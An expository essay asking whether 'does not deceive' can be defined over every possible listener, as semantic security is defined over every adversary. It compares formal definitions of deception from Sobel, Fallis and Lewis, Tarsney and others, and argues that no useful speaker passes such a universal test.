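# Can "does not deceive" be defined over every possible listener, as semantic security is defined over every adversary?

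## What semantic security promises and what it means to deceive

Semantic security is the standard definition of what it means for an encryption scheme to keep a message secret. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced it in a 1984 paper. It covers every eavesdropper who works within stated limits on computing power, including eavesdroppers whose methods nobody has invented yet. An equally broad promise of honesty would be useful to anyone who relies on a seller, a witness or a computer system for information, because it would cover the speaker's whole audience and not just the people who have tested it so far. Whether anyone can define "this speaker does not deceive" over all possible listeners in the same way depends on exactly what semantic security promises and what counts as deception.

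### The definition of semantic security

A sender uses a secret key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext). An adversary is any algorithm, within stated limits, that tries to defeat the encryption scheme. In the lecture notes *Encryption*, Reyzin credits the definition of semantic security to Goldwasser and Micali and explains informally that a scheme is semantically secure if whatever an adversary can efficiently work out about the plaintext with the ciphertext, it could also have worked out without it.

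This definition is an indirect way of saying that the ciphertext reveals nothing about the plaintext. If it instead required that nobody holding the ciphertext could state any fact about the plaintext, every scheme would fail, because, as Lindell (2017) points out in *How To Simulate It*, an adversary may already know that the plaintext is English text. Comparing an adversary who has the ciphertext with one who doesn't ensures that such prior knowledge isn't counted against the encryption.

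Vadhan and Rosen (2006), in *Private-Key Encryption*, write the comparison as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, a scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient adversary A there is an efficient algorithm A′ such that, for every message distribution M and every function f,

Pr[A(E(M)) = f(M)] ≤ Pr[A′(1ⁿ) = f(M)] + a negligible term.

M is a random plaintext, drawn from whatever distribution describes what the sender might send, and E(M) is its encryption under a random key. The function f picks out the information the adversary wants, which could be the entire plaintext or only its first bit. *Semantic Security* (2002), a short web note, uses the example of whether the plaintext contains twice as many 1s as 0s. The left side is the probability that A computes f(M) correctly from the ciphertext, and the right side is the probability that A′ does so without the ciphertext.

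The number n is the security parameter, which the sender and receiver choose according to how much protection they want. The notation 1ⁿ means n written as a string of n ones. "Efficient" means running in time at most polynomial in n. A quantity is "negligible" if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

Since A′ learns nothing about the particular plaintext, its best option is to guess the most probable value of f(M). An adversary can be right most of the time without breaking the scheme, because if f takes the same value for nearly all plaintexts, both A and A′ will guess it.

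The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. A′ comes after A in the definition, so its construction may depend on A, and it has to. An adversary that always answers 0 is always right when f is constantly 0, and one that always answers 1 is always right when f is constantly 1. No single A′ can match both, because its answers do not vary with f. But A′ comes before M and f, so the same A′ has to work for every habit the sender may have and every question the adversary may ask.

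Lindell shows how to construct a suitable A′ from any adversary A. A′ generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeroes as long as the real plaintext, runs A on the result, and outputs whatever A outputs. Cryptographers call such an A′ a simulator because it imitates the real situation for A without having the protected information. The ciphertext it gives A encrypts only zeroes, but the imitation is good enough if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the encryptions of two equally long messages. If A did noticeably better on the real ciphertext than on the encrypted zeroes, anyone could distinguish the two by running A and checking its answer, which contradicts the assumption. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme is semantically secure exactly when its encryptions are indistinguishable in this sense, a result that Reyzin says surprises many people.

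A fuller version of the definition also hands both algorithms the length of the plaintext and some auxiliary information about it, meaning anything the adversary knows from other sources, for instance from watching how the recipient behaves. Both sides of the comparison get it, so it cancels. (The same allowance for outside knowledge defeated an early attempt to define privacy for statistical databases, and differential privacy grew out of that failure.)

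### One encrypted bit

The smallest example is a one-time pad for a single bit. The message is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The sender and receiver have tossed a fair coin in advance and recorded the result as a key bit. If the key is 0, the sender transmits the message bit unchanged, and if the key is 1, the sender flips it first. The receiver uses the key to undo any flip.

Suppose an eavesdropper initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, then sees a ciphertext of 0. Either the message was "no" and the key was 0, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or the message was "yes" and the key was 1, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Given the ciphertext, the probability of "yes" is 0.35 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.7, the same as before. It is also 0.7 if the ciphertext is 1.

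Clever computation would not help her, because any computation on one bit, however long it runs, assigns one guess to ciphertext 0 and one to ciphertext 1, and there are only four ways to do that.

| Rule for guessing the message | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.7 |
| Always "no" | 0.3 |
| Same as the ciphertext | 0.5 |
| Opposite of the ciphertext | 0.5 |

If she randomises among these rules, her score is a weighted average of the four numbers, so it cannot exceed the 0.7 she would get by always guessing "yes".

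The key bits must come from a fair coin. Vadhan and Rosen list among their insecure schemes a pad whose key bits are 1 with probability 0.49. This flaw doesn't help the eavesdropper above. Her probability of "yes" moves to about 0.71 or 0.69 depending on the ciphertext, so "yes" is still the better guess and she is still right 70% of the time. But if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, she can guess that the message bit equals the ciphertext bit and be right 51% of the time, against 50% for blind guessing. That gap of 0.01 does not shrink as n grows, so the scheme fails. Under a definition limited to the first distribution, the scheme would have counted as secure, which is a good practical reason to include the words "for every M".

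### Why a promise about every adversary is affordable

The one-time pad is secure against every possible algorithm because the ciphertext is statistically independent of the message, and so is anything computed from it. This is Claude Shannon's older condition of perfect secrecy, which requires each plaintext to be as probable after the ciphertext is seen as it was before. The lecture notes *one-time pad* point out that this condition does not mention an adversary.

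Vadhan and Rosen note that a scheme that keeps information about the message out of the ciphertext needs nearly as many possible keys as possible messages, even if the sender tolerates a small error. The key must therefore be about as long as everything it protects. Practical schemes use much shorter keys, and their ciphertexts do contain information about the message. In public-key encryption, where anyone may know the encryption key, Reyzin stresses that this key and the ciphertext together completely determine the plaintext. The sender is protected because no efficient computation can use that information.

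Either way, post-processing (any further computation on the message after it arrives) does not help the adversary. Suppose that A extracts something from the ciphertext and a second program then works on A's output. If both are efficient, running them in sequence is also efficient, so the definition already covers the pair as a single adversary. Nobody has to examine adversaries one by one, because the whole guarantee follows from the fact that no efficient algorithm can tell the ciphertexts apart.

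Incompetent adversaries don't pose a problem for the definition either. In the example, an adversary who misreads a ciphertext and answers "no" will be right 30% of the time, and the simulator built from her will do just as badly. The definition requires only that the ciphertext not help the adversary, so a ciphertext that misleads her doesn't breach secrecy.

The definition limits the adversary's running time, because an adversary with unlimited time could try every key when the key is short. A non-asymptotic version, also in Vadhan and Rosen, replaces "polynomial" and "negligible" with numbers t and ε, and requires that no program running for at most t steps gain more than ε. Their example of t is 2¹⁰⁰ cycles on a Pentium D processor. Their definition also assumes that the sender uses each key only once and that the adversary listens but does not interfere.

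Real adversaries have stepped outside such assumptions. Reyzin describes PKCS #1 version 1.5, a widely used standard for RSA encryption that people once believed secure even against adversaries who can submit ciphertexts of their choosing and learn from the response. Daniel Bleichenbacher published a reasonably practical attack of exactly that kind in 1998. Poor random numbers, keys stored under weak passwords, and an impostor who substitutes his own public key for the recipient's can also expose a secret. The definition covers none of these, though it has no exceptions within its stated limits.

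### Speakers, listeners and belief rules

A similar definition of honesty needs an equally explicit model of communication. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) supplies one from economics. The world can be in any of a set of possible states, each with a prior probability. A speaker observes the true state and sends a message, following a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The listener sees the message but not the state. A belief rule describes the listener's beliefs by assigning to each message a probability distribution over the states. At this stage, the belief rule need not be sensible.

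Lying and deceiving are distinct in this model. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the true state is one of these". The speaker lies by sending such a message when the true state, as the speaker understands it, is not among them. This definition does not involve a listener, so an observer can determine whether a message was a lie without knowing how anyone took it. People seem to use the word "lie" in a similar way. Sobel describes an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories, covering every combination of three features of a statement: it is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief counted most.

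Deception does need a listener, because to deceive is to leave someone with a worse belief. Suppose a house seller knows that the roof leaks, and the buyer is somewhat wary. The buyer puts the probability of a leak at 0.2 after hearing "the roof is sound", 0.7 after hearing "the roof leaks", and 0.5 if the seller does not mention the roof. Saying "the roof is sound" then deceives the buyer by Sobel's definition, since another available message would have left the truth with a higher probability. Sobel's general condition is that the belief after the message must be a mixture of the belief that some alternative message would have produced and a belief that rules out the truth. With two states, this just means that the truth gets a lower probability than it would have after the alternative message. With more than two, the condition is stricter, because no false state may lose a larger share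 of its probability than the true state does, relative to the belief after the alternative message.

"Worse" requires a comparison. Sobel compares a message with the other messages the speaker could have sent, and he deliberately gives no special weight to what the listener believed beforehand. By his definition, the seller who keeps quiet about the roof also deceives, because 0.5 is less than 0.7. Many people would call that withholding information and reserve "deceiving" for something more active, so his choice of comparison is open to dispute.

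People often lie without deceiving anyone. If every seller exaggerates and every buyer discounts the exaggeration correctly, the claims are false but nobody is misinformed. Sobel gives the example of letters of recommendation. No one can deceive a listener whose belief rule returns the same belief whatever the message. Deception without lies is at least as familiar. In another story from Coleman's work on lying, retold in James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before.

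### The place of intention

Philosophers have usually required more for deception than a bad effect on belief. On the traditional definition, as Mahon sets it out, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The corresponding definition of lying is stating something one believes false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. Deceiving, unlike lying, therefore requires success. If a pupil says she has no homework when she knows she does, and nobody believes her, she has lied but deceived no one. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation invents a hiding place for his comrade, and the comrade turns out to be hiding there. The prisoner lied, but his interrogators ended up with a true belief about where to look.

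The intention condition excludes accidents. Without it, a white object would deceive anyone who saw it in red light. In another of Mahon's cases, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers say that she has misled Paul without deceiving him. Philosophers still dispute whether deception can be unintentional, and Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan are among those who accept that it can.

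Some recent writers on computer systems leave intention out of their definitions of deception so that they can describe a system's behaviour without first settling whether it has intentions. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a system's signals as deceptive when they lead the receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Sobel's formal definition requires neither benefit nor intention, though his informal gloss calls deception deliberate.

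The version without intention is the natural one to compare with semantic security. Whether an encryption scheme is secure depends on what its ciphertexts allow others to compute, not on the designer's good faith. A parallel definition of honesty would be based on how a speaker's messages change listeners' beliefs. It would put Steffi's slip in the same class as Mary's evasion, and anyone who thinks deception is essentially a wrong done on purpose will say that it defines something else. But it would make "does not deceive" a relation between the speaker's rule and the listener's, which one can try to assert for all listeners at once.

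Sobel proves that if the set of messages is finite, then for any given belief rule the speaker has some strategy that does not deceive a listener with that rule. The strategy can depend on the rule, so the speaker adapts to a known listener. For example, a traveller going to Pinsk may have a companion who takes everything he says for a lie, and who will conclude from "Pinsk" that he is going to Minsk. If the traveller knows this, he can choose his words accordingly. In semantic security the order is reversed, because the designer fixes the scheme first and any adversary may then attack it. If we replace "every adversary" with "every listener", the question is whether a speaker can choose one rule in advance, without knowing who is listening, that leaves no possible listener with a worse belief.

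## Stating non-deception as a claim about every listener

If we model the definition of non-deception on semantic security, it reads as follows. A speaker does not deceive if, for every listener L, every state θ, and every message m the speaker may send in θ, L's belief after m is no further from the truth than a baseline. In symbols, let σ(m | θ) be the probability that the speaker sends m in state θ, and let µ_L(θ | m) be the probability that L gives to θ after hearing m. The condition is

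for all L, all θ, and all m with σ(m | θ) > 0: µ_L(· | m) is no further from θ than b.

The dot stands for L's whole distribution over states, and b is the baseline belief, which may depend on L and on θ.

Nobody can apply this definition yet, because it does not specify how to decide which of two beliefs is further from the truth, or what the baseline b is. Semantic security specifies both, since it compares two probabilities of answering correctly and its baseline is what an algorithm can achieve without the ciphertext. Writers on deception have made different choices for these missing parts, and whether a true sentence counts as deceptive can depend on the choice.

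An example helps to compare them. A patient has a lump, which could be a harmless cyst, an infection or a tumour. The laboratory finds that there is no infection and that the cells come from a tumour. The doctor tells her only that there is no infection. She trusts him, takes his words literally and reads nothing into what he leaves out (Sobel calls such a listener credulous). So she rules out infection and raises her probabilities of a cyst and a tumour in proportion.

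| What the doctor says | Cyst | Infection | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "The test found no infection" | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| "You have a tumour" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Which belief is further from the truth

With two states, a belief is one number, the probability of the true state, and a lower number is further from the truth. With three states, two beliefs can also differ in how they spread probability over the false states. The patient's probability of a tumour, the true state, improved from 0.10 to 0.14, but her probability of a cyst, a false state, rose from 0.60 to 0.86.

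The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. The doctor's sentence is misleading by that test. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that the test is too broad. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities go from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The probability of one wrong cup has gone up, but seeing that the third cup is empty has hardly misled you. They also point out that a change of belief and its exact reversal can both be misleading by Skyrms's test. Suppose that three states start out equally probable and the first is true. A signal that raises the first two to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5 is misleading because the second state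 is false. A signal that undoes the change is also misleading because it raises the third state, which is false too.

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy. The logarithmic rule scores a belief by −ln of the probability it gives to the true state, so the distribution of the rest doesn't affect the score. The Brier rule takes the gap between each state's probability and the right answer (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), squares the gaps and adds them up. A higher score is worse on both rules. Fallis and Lewis don't take a side, because all the proposed measures agree on the cases needed for their argument.

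The measures give opposite results for the doctor's patient, however. A true statement that rules out a false possibility improves her logarithmic score from 2.30 to 1.95 but worsens her Brier score from 1.26 to 1.47, because she is now confident of something false. Whether the statement took her further from the truth therefore depends on the measure.

In the slides *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) lists several more ways to rank beliefs and matches each to a kind of decision the listener might face. One, like the logarithmic rule, depends only on the probability of the true state. The most demanding, which he calls strong deception, ranks one belief as further from the truth than another only if the second is a mixture of the first and certainty of the truth. The false states must then have the same relative probabilities in both beliefs, which is rare with three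 or more states, so most pairs of beliefs can't be ranked.

When two beliefs can't be ranked, the phrase "no further from the truth" is ambiguous. It could mean that the belief does not rank as further away, or that it ranks as at least as close. Sobel calls a message deceptive only if some alternative ranks strictly better, so an unranked alternative doesn't make a message deceptive. On that reading, a more demanding ranking, which leaves more pairs unranked, makes non-deception easier to promise but also makes the promise weaker.

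### The listener's prior

The most obvious baseline is what the listener believed before the message. With the logarithmic rule, the condition becomes

µ_L(θ | m) ≥ P_L(θ),

where P_L is L's prior. This is the closest counterpart to semantic security, whose simulator also has to manage without the message. It doesn't blame the speaker for ignorance the listener already had. Fallis and Lewis judge misleadingness this way, though they also require that the sender benefit before they call a misleading signal deceptive.

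By this baseline and the logarithmic rule, the doctor does not deceive his patient, since 0.14 is more than 0.10. He wouldn't deceive her by saying nothing either. Fallis and Lewis would accept that, because they distinguish deceiving someone from keeping her in the dark. But they admit that their view has an awkward consequence. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When this mimicry was new, the signal misled the males by making a mate seem much more probable than a predator. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the real mix of senders, the signal only rules out that nobody is there, which raises the probabilities of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the signal no longer misleads and so is not deceptive, although they agree that it seems deceptive.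 Others, including Chisholm and Feehan, hold that preventing someone from becoming better informed is enough for deception.

Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline for two reasons. The first is that a message can then count as deceptive without influencing belief. Suppose a house buyer thinks the probability of a leaking roof is 0.5, but lowers it to 0.3 as soon as she meets any seller, whatever he says or leaves out. If the roof does leak, her belief has become less accurate, but the seller's choice of message made no difference. The second reason is that, by this standard, the seller cannot avoid deceiving her. Sobel considers it essential to any notion of deception that the speaker can always avoid it, and that nobody can deceive a listener who ignores the message.

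He adds that the second problem arises only outside equilibrium, that is, when the listener's beliefs do not fit the speaker's actual behaviour. This is a fair defence of the prior when listeners are known to reason well, but it doesn't help a definition meant to cover every listener, including the strange buyer.

The seller might not leave the prior unchanged by saying nothing, because in Sobel's model silence is a message like any other, and listeners may draw conclusions from it. For example, a patient waiting for a result who hears nothing from her doctor will probably start to worry.

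### The best belief another message would have produced

Sobel's own baseline is the set of beliefs that the speaker could have produced by saying something else. His definition is that m is deceptive, given the true state θ and a belief rule µ, if there is another message n with µ(θ | n) > 0, a number p with 0 ≤ p < 1, and a distribution ρ with ρ(θ) = 0, such that

µ(· | m) = p µ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ.

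This is the mixture condition from the previous section in symbols, with ρ as the belief that rules out the truth. The requirement that µ(θ | n) be positive covers the case in which no message could persuade the listener that θ is even possible, and there Sobel does not want to call anything deceptive. With two states, the whole condition reduces to

µ(θ | m) < µ(θ | n) for some available n.

By this definition the doctor does deceive the patient. Her belief after "no infection" is a weighted average of the belief she would have had after "You have a tumour" (weight 0.14) and certainty that she has a cyst (weight 0.86). Saying nothing would also deceive her, because it would leave her probability of a tumour at 0.10.

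If silence leaves the listener's prior unchanged, Sobel's test includes a comparison with the prior, because silence is one of the alternatives. The test is stricter than that comparison alone, since the speaker must also do as well as every other message would have done. Sobel acknowledges that partial disclosure is therefore deceptive in his sense whenever full disclosure was possible, even though it improves on the prior. This holds even in his example of a game where the speaker may withhold information but cannot make false claims.

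Deception, on this definition, is not necessarily wrong. Sobel allows that a doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may be protecting the patient. But the definition makes "this speaker does not deceive" a very demanding promise. A doctor who respects a patient's request not to hear bad news would break that promise, though most people would not call him dishonest.

Whether a message is deceptive also depends on which other messages were available. Suppose the hospital allows this doctor to report only the infection result. "The test found no infection" is then the best message available to him, so it stops being deceptive, although the patient hears the same words and ends up with the same belief. In real cases somebody has to decide what the alternatives were. In his slides, Sobel discusses advertisements which claimed that children who ate Kellogg's Frosted Mini-Wheats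 were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. In the study behind the claim, half the children showed no increase. The alternatives he lists are a complete description of the evidence, or comments on other characteristics of the cereal. For Volkswagen's advertising of its diesel cars as environmentally harmless, he lists telling the truth and saying nothing. These choices seem reasonable, but the definition doesn't determine them.

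### The belief the listener would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, still compares the listener's beliefs before and after a message, but he measures their distance from the belief she would herself endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions rather than from the true state. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to increase that distance. Conditions are semi-ideal if she has been presented with all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions.

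For a yes-or-no question, let p be her initial probability of "yes", q the one she would endorse, and r her probability after the statement. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

|r − q| > |p − q|.

A statement can therefore deceive by being too persuasive. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.7, a statement that raises her credence in "yes" to 0.95 is deceptive even if "yes" is correct. For questions with more than two answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

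Tarsney proposes this as a standard for text written by AI systems. He doesn't use truth itself as the standard because a system that aimed to give people true or well-supported beliefs might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines, so that people go on believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Someone, perhaps the system's developer or a regulator, would also have to decide which beliefs are true or well supported. One can find out, at least roughly, what people endorse after reading the evidence by giving it to them and asking, though Tarsney concedes that doing this properly would take thousands of hours of human work for a single language model.

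The definition at first gives a fairly sensible answer in the doctor's case. Suppose that the patient, after studying the laboratory report and the medical literature, would put the probability of a tumour at 0.95 and of a cyst at 0.05. The doctor's sentence raised her probability for a tumour from 0.10 to 0.14, which is closer to the belief she would endorse, but it also raised her probability for a cyst from 0.60 to 0.86, which is further away. By this definition, he deceived her about the cyst but not about the tumour, which is close to the complaint she might make herself.

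However, Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, and the patient's laboratory report isn't. Without it, she might endorse roughly the 0.10 she started with. A doctor who told her plainly that she has a tumour would then move her away from the belief she would endorse, and the full truth would count as deceptive. The definition suits statements on public matters, but it needs a wider notion of what is available to cover a speaker who knows something the public doesn't, which is the usual situation in Sobel's model.

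A claim about every listener must also cover people who would keep a mistaken belief even after reading all the evidence. By Tarsney's standard, a true statement that leads such a person to give up the mistake deceives her. He accepts a standard of this kind because he doesn't want AI systems to be paternalistic, but under it the same statement can deceive one listener and not another, even if both change their minds in the same way.

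### What the speaker expects

Another approach judges a message by the effect the speaker expects it to have. *a criteron for deception*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, defines deception as misinformation "on expectation". A speaker deceives a listener with a statement s if the speaker expects s to make the listener more surprised to learn the truth. The formula is

E[−ln q(ω | s)] > E[−ln q(ω)],

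where ω is the actual state and q is the listener's probability for it, with s on the left and without s on the right. The expectation E averages over everything the speaker is unsure about, including both the state of the world and what the listener believes. The baseline is again the listener's belief before the message, but as the speaker imagines it. Someone who passes on a falsehood that he believes does not deceive by this definition, because he expects it to inform.

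The essay also considers a simpler version, in which a statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to move the listener's beliefs further from the speaker's own. The two versions give different results for a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. He expects the cardiologist to become confident of some specific diagnosis that he, knowing no cardiology, considers unlikely. So he expects the cardiologist's beliefs to move further from his own, but not further from the truth. Under the simpler version, his honest description would be deceptive, which is why the essay favors the version based on surprise.

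The doctor in the example knows that the patient has a tumour. If he tells her "no infection" and is sure that she will take it literally, he expects her surprise at the truth to fall from 2.30 to 1.95, so he does not deceive her. Suppose instead he thinks that only half of all patients take the words literally, and that the other half hear them as the all-clear and give a tumour a probability of only 0.02. The surprise for that second group is 3.91, which brings the average to 2.93. Because this is more than 2.30, the same words now count as deceptive, even when he says them to a patient who takes them literally and ends up slightly better informed.

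Averaging like this replaces "for all L" with the speaker's guess about the audience. A message that badly misleads a few people can then pass if the speaker expects it to help enough others.

### Whose belief rule, and what Sobel proves

Sobel's definition also depends on the speaker's view of the listener, because the belief rule µ represents how the speaker thinks the listener will interpret each message. When speaker and listener start from different priors, Sobel says that the beliefs in his definitions should be the speaker's, and he notes that intending to deceive may then differ from actually deceiving. If a doctor wrongly assumes that his patient will take "no infection" as an ominous hint, the definition applies to the hint he imagines, not to the relief she feels. A guarantee for listeners has to use the listener's actual rule as µ instead. The mathematics doesn't change, because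 it works for any µ.

The result mentioned earlier, that with finitely many messages the speaker has a non-deceptive strategy for any given µ, is Sobel's Proposition 3. He doesn't write out a proof, but there is a short one. In each state θ, let the speaker send a message m that maximizes µ(θ | m). If m were deceptive, then by definition there would be a message n with µ(θ | n) > 0 and µ(θ | m) = p µ(θ | n), because ρ assigns the true state probability zero. Since p is less than 1, µ(θ | n) would be greater than µ(θ | m), which contradicts the choice of m.

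The argument requires a best message, which always exists when the set of messages is finite. With infinitely many messages, there may be none. For example, if message k leads the listener to assign probability 1 − 1/k to the truth, message k + 1 is always better. Sobel notes that the result still holds in continuous models under mild conditions.

Under the proposition, the doctor should say "You have a tumour" to the patient in the table, since that gives the truth the highest probability. He chooses these words by looking up her belief rule, but a speaker who must fix a single σ for all listeners cannot do that.

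## Why no speaker passes the test for every listener

The definition covers every possible belief rule, so a speaker fails if even one rule would leave a listener who follows it with a worse belief. Such a rule exists for every speaker, even one who says nothing.

### With no limit on belief rules

For any true state θ and any message m that the speaker may send in it, there is a possible listener who starts with some doubt about θ and doubts it more after hearing m. The model allows such a listener because it does not require belief rules to be sensible. If the baseline is her prior, m deceives her.

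Suppose a second patient starts with the same beliefs as the doctor's patient: 0.60 for a cyst, 0.30 for an infection and 0.10 for a tumour. The doctor tells her plainly that she has a tumour. She responds by lowering her probability for a tumour to 0.01 and raising those for a cyst and an infection to 0.66 and 0.33. By the definition, the doctor has deceived her, even though the doctor told her the whole truth.

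Her new belief is further from the truth however one measures the distance. She lowered the probability of the true state and raised those of the false states in proportion to their earlier probabilities, so her old belief is a mixture of her new belief and certainty of the truth. This is the relation Sobel requires for strong deception. Her logarithmic score worsens from 2.30 to 4.61, and her Brier score from 1.26 to 1.52.

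Staying silent is no safer, because some possible patient will conclude from the silence that she is well. Silence avoids this problem only if nobody notices it, and in that case there is hardly a speaker to assess.

The other baselines fail in much the same way. If the baseline is the best belief that another message would have produced, the speaker fails the test with a listener who would have believed the truth after hearing a different message. Only a speaker with a single available message avoids this. If the baseline is the belief the listener would endorse on reflection, the speaker fails with a listener who moves away from that belief when she hears m.

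This argument doesn't depend on σ, the speaker's rule for choosing messages, so a scrupulous doctor and a swindler both fail for the same reason. A definition that every speaker passes, or that every useful speaker fails, is vacuous because it doesn't separate honest speakers from dishonest ones.

### Listeners who ignore empty messages

One might reply that nobody should have to answer for listeners as strange as these. The speaker could narrow the listener class, which is the set of listeners for whom he claims the guarantee. A modest restriction is that they must not change their beliefs in response to a message that carries no information. A message that the speaker sometimes sends carries no information if he is equally likely to send it in every state, so that σ(m | θ) is the same for all θ. For such a message, the restriction requires

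µ_L(· | m) = P_L.

This excludes a patient who draws conclusions from a doctor's silence even though the doctor never phones anyone. It also excludes the house buyer who becomes more optimistic about the roof whenever she meets a seller.

Some speakers now pass. If none of a speaker's messages carries any information, nobody in the class changes her mind, so nobody's belief gets worse than her prior. But no other speaker passes. Suppose the speaker is more likely to send m in state θ₁ than in state θ₂. Then he must sometimes send it in θ₁, and the restriction says nothing about how listeners respond. The class therefore still includes a contrarian listener, who reads evidence backwards. With two states, Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by

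σ(m | θ₁) / σ(m | θ₂).

The contrarian divides by this ratio instead. If θ₁ is true, m moves her further from the truth. If the speaker also never sends m in θ₂, the contrarian rules out θ₁, the true state, altogether. With more than two states, the class still includes listeners who respond to m as the second patient responded to her diagnosis.

With the prior as baseline, a speaker passes the test for every listener in this class exactly when his messages are statistically independent of the state. This is Shannon's condition of perfect secrecy, with the state in place of the plaintext and the message in place of the ciphertext. Every useful speaker fails this test, so the definition is still vacuous.

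Even some of these speakers fail when the baseline is the best alternative message. For example, a doctor might answer "no comment" to every patient, though he is free to say "You have a tumour". Bayes' rule doesn't tell a patient how to interpret a sentence that this doctor never uses. If she would believe "You have a tumour", then "no comment" deceives her whenever she has a tumour. Sobel describes a similar case, in which every speaker sends the same message, but any other message would convince the listener that one particular state is true. A speaker in that state deceives by sending the usual message.

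### Two buyers who read the seller in opposite ways

Two listeners are enough to create the problem. Suppose a seller knows that his roof leaks, and two buyers each give a leak a probability of 0.5. He can send message A, "the roof leaks", or message B, "the roof is sound". Rosa believes with 0.9 confidence that the seller tells the truth. Carl believes with 0.9 confidence that sellers say the opposite of the truth. If the seller says nothing about the roof, both buyers stay at 0.5.

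| Seller's choice | Rosa's probability of a leak | Carl's probability of a leak | Deceived, with the prior as baseline | Deceived, with the best alternative as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Carl | Carl |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | Rosa | Rosa |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither | Both |

If the roof were sound, A and B would swap roles. With the prior as baseline, silence is the only choice that passes for both buyers, and it gives them no information. With the best alternative as baseline, no choice passes for both, because each buyer could have reached 0.9 with the right words for that buyer.

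Tossing a coin to choose between A and B doesn't help, because the seller still deceives one of the buyers every time. It is also worse than silence on average. Measured by the logarithmic rule, each buyer's expected surprise at the truth is 1.20, compared with 0.69 if the seller says nothing.

Sobel's Proposition 3 still holds, because each buyer taken alone has a strategy that suits them. For Rosa, the seller should say A when the roof leaks and B when it is sound, and for Carl he should do the reverse. The proposition has the form

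for every L there is a σ that does not deceive L.

The counterpart of semantic security would have to be

there is a σ that, for every L, does not deceive L.

Only the first statement is true of Rosa and Carl. The second puts the quantifiers, "for every" and "there is", in the opposite order.

Economists have used listeners like Carl in their models, though he may seem contrived. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models how one side misrepresents its intentions to another, starting from the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. Some listeners in the model believe whatever the sender announces, and others believe that she will not do what she says. A still more suspicious listener might think that the sender expects disbelief and is therefore telling the truth, and so believe her. When there are only two possible plans, each further round of suspicion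 reverses the conclusion again, so every such listener interprets the announcement as either Rosa or Carl would.

Carl's belief rule is not defective in itself, either. Sobel proves that when messages cost nothing to send, any equilibrium remains an equilibrium if everyone relabels the messages in the same way. There could be a housing market in which sellers of leaking houses always say "sound", and every regular buyer understands them. Carl would do well in that market, and Rosa would buy a leaking house. Davis (2020) explains in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* that words have no built-in meanings. A child learns what "dog" means because people point at dogs when they say it. Carl may have learned his associations from worse sellers than this one. We can call him mistaken only by comparing his rule with what this seller does.

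### One listener or an audience

If Carl is the only buyer, the seller of a leaking house can avoid deceiving him by lying, like the traveller to Pinsk. If the seller meets Carl and Rosa separately, he can say something different to each, as long as they don't tell each other what he said, but he can't do this in an advertisement that both will read.

Such differences also arise among ordinary, reasonable listeners. Two competent English speakers can understand "The committee tabled the proposal" in opposite ways, because to table a proposal means to put it forward for discussion in Britain and to set it aside in the United States. Sobel mentions different dialects as one reason a listener may receive a different message from the one the speaker sent.

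He also discusses a model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani in which speakers exaggerate and some listeners are credulous. As an illustration, suppose sellers customarily add two points when they rate a house out of ten. When the seller of a house that deserves a five says "seven", a buyer who knows the custom correctly concludes that it is a five, while a credulous buyer concludes that it is a seven. If the seller breaks with the custom and says "five", the credulous buyer gets it right but the experienced buyer concludes that the house is a three, so any rating the seller gives misinforms at least one of them.

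A speaker could decide that misleading a few people is acceptable. If the seller only wants to reduce the audience's average surprise at the truth, message A is better than silence when more than about 73% of the buyers are like Rosa. That may be a sensible policy for writing advertisements, but it gives Carl no guarantee, and the percentage depends on who is reading.

Longer explanations can help when the speaker knows his audience. British and American readers understand "The committee postponed the proposal" in the same way, because they share a meaning for "postpone" that they lack for "table". Likewise, the seller might show both buyers the damp patch on the ceiling if he knows that both would accept it as evidence of a leak.

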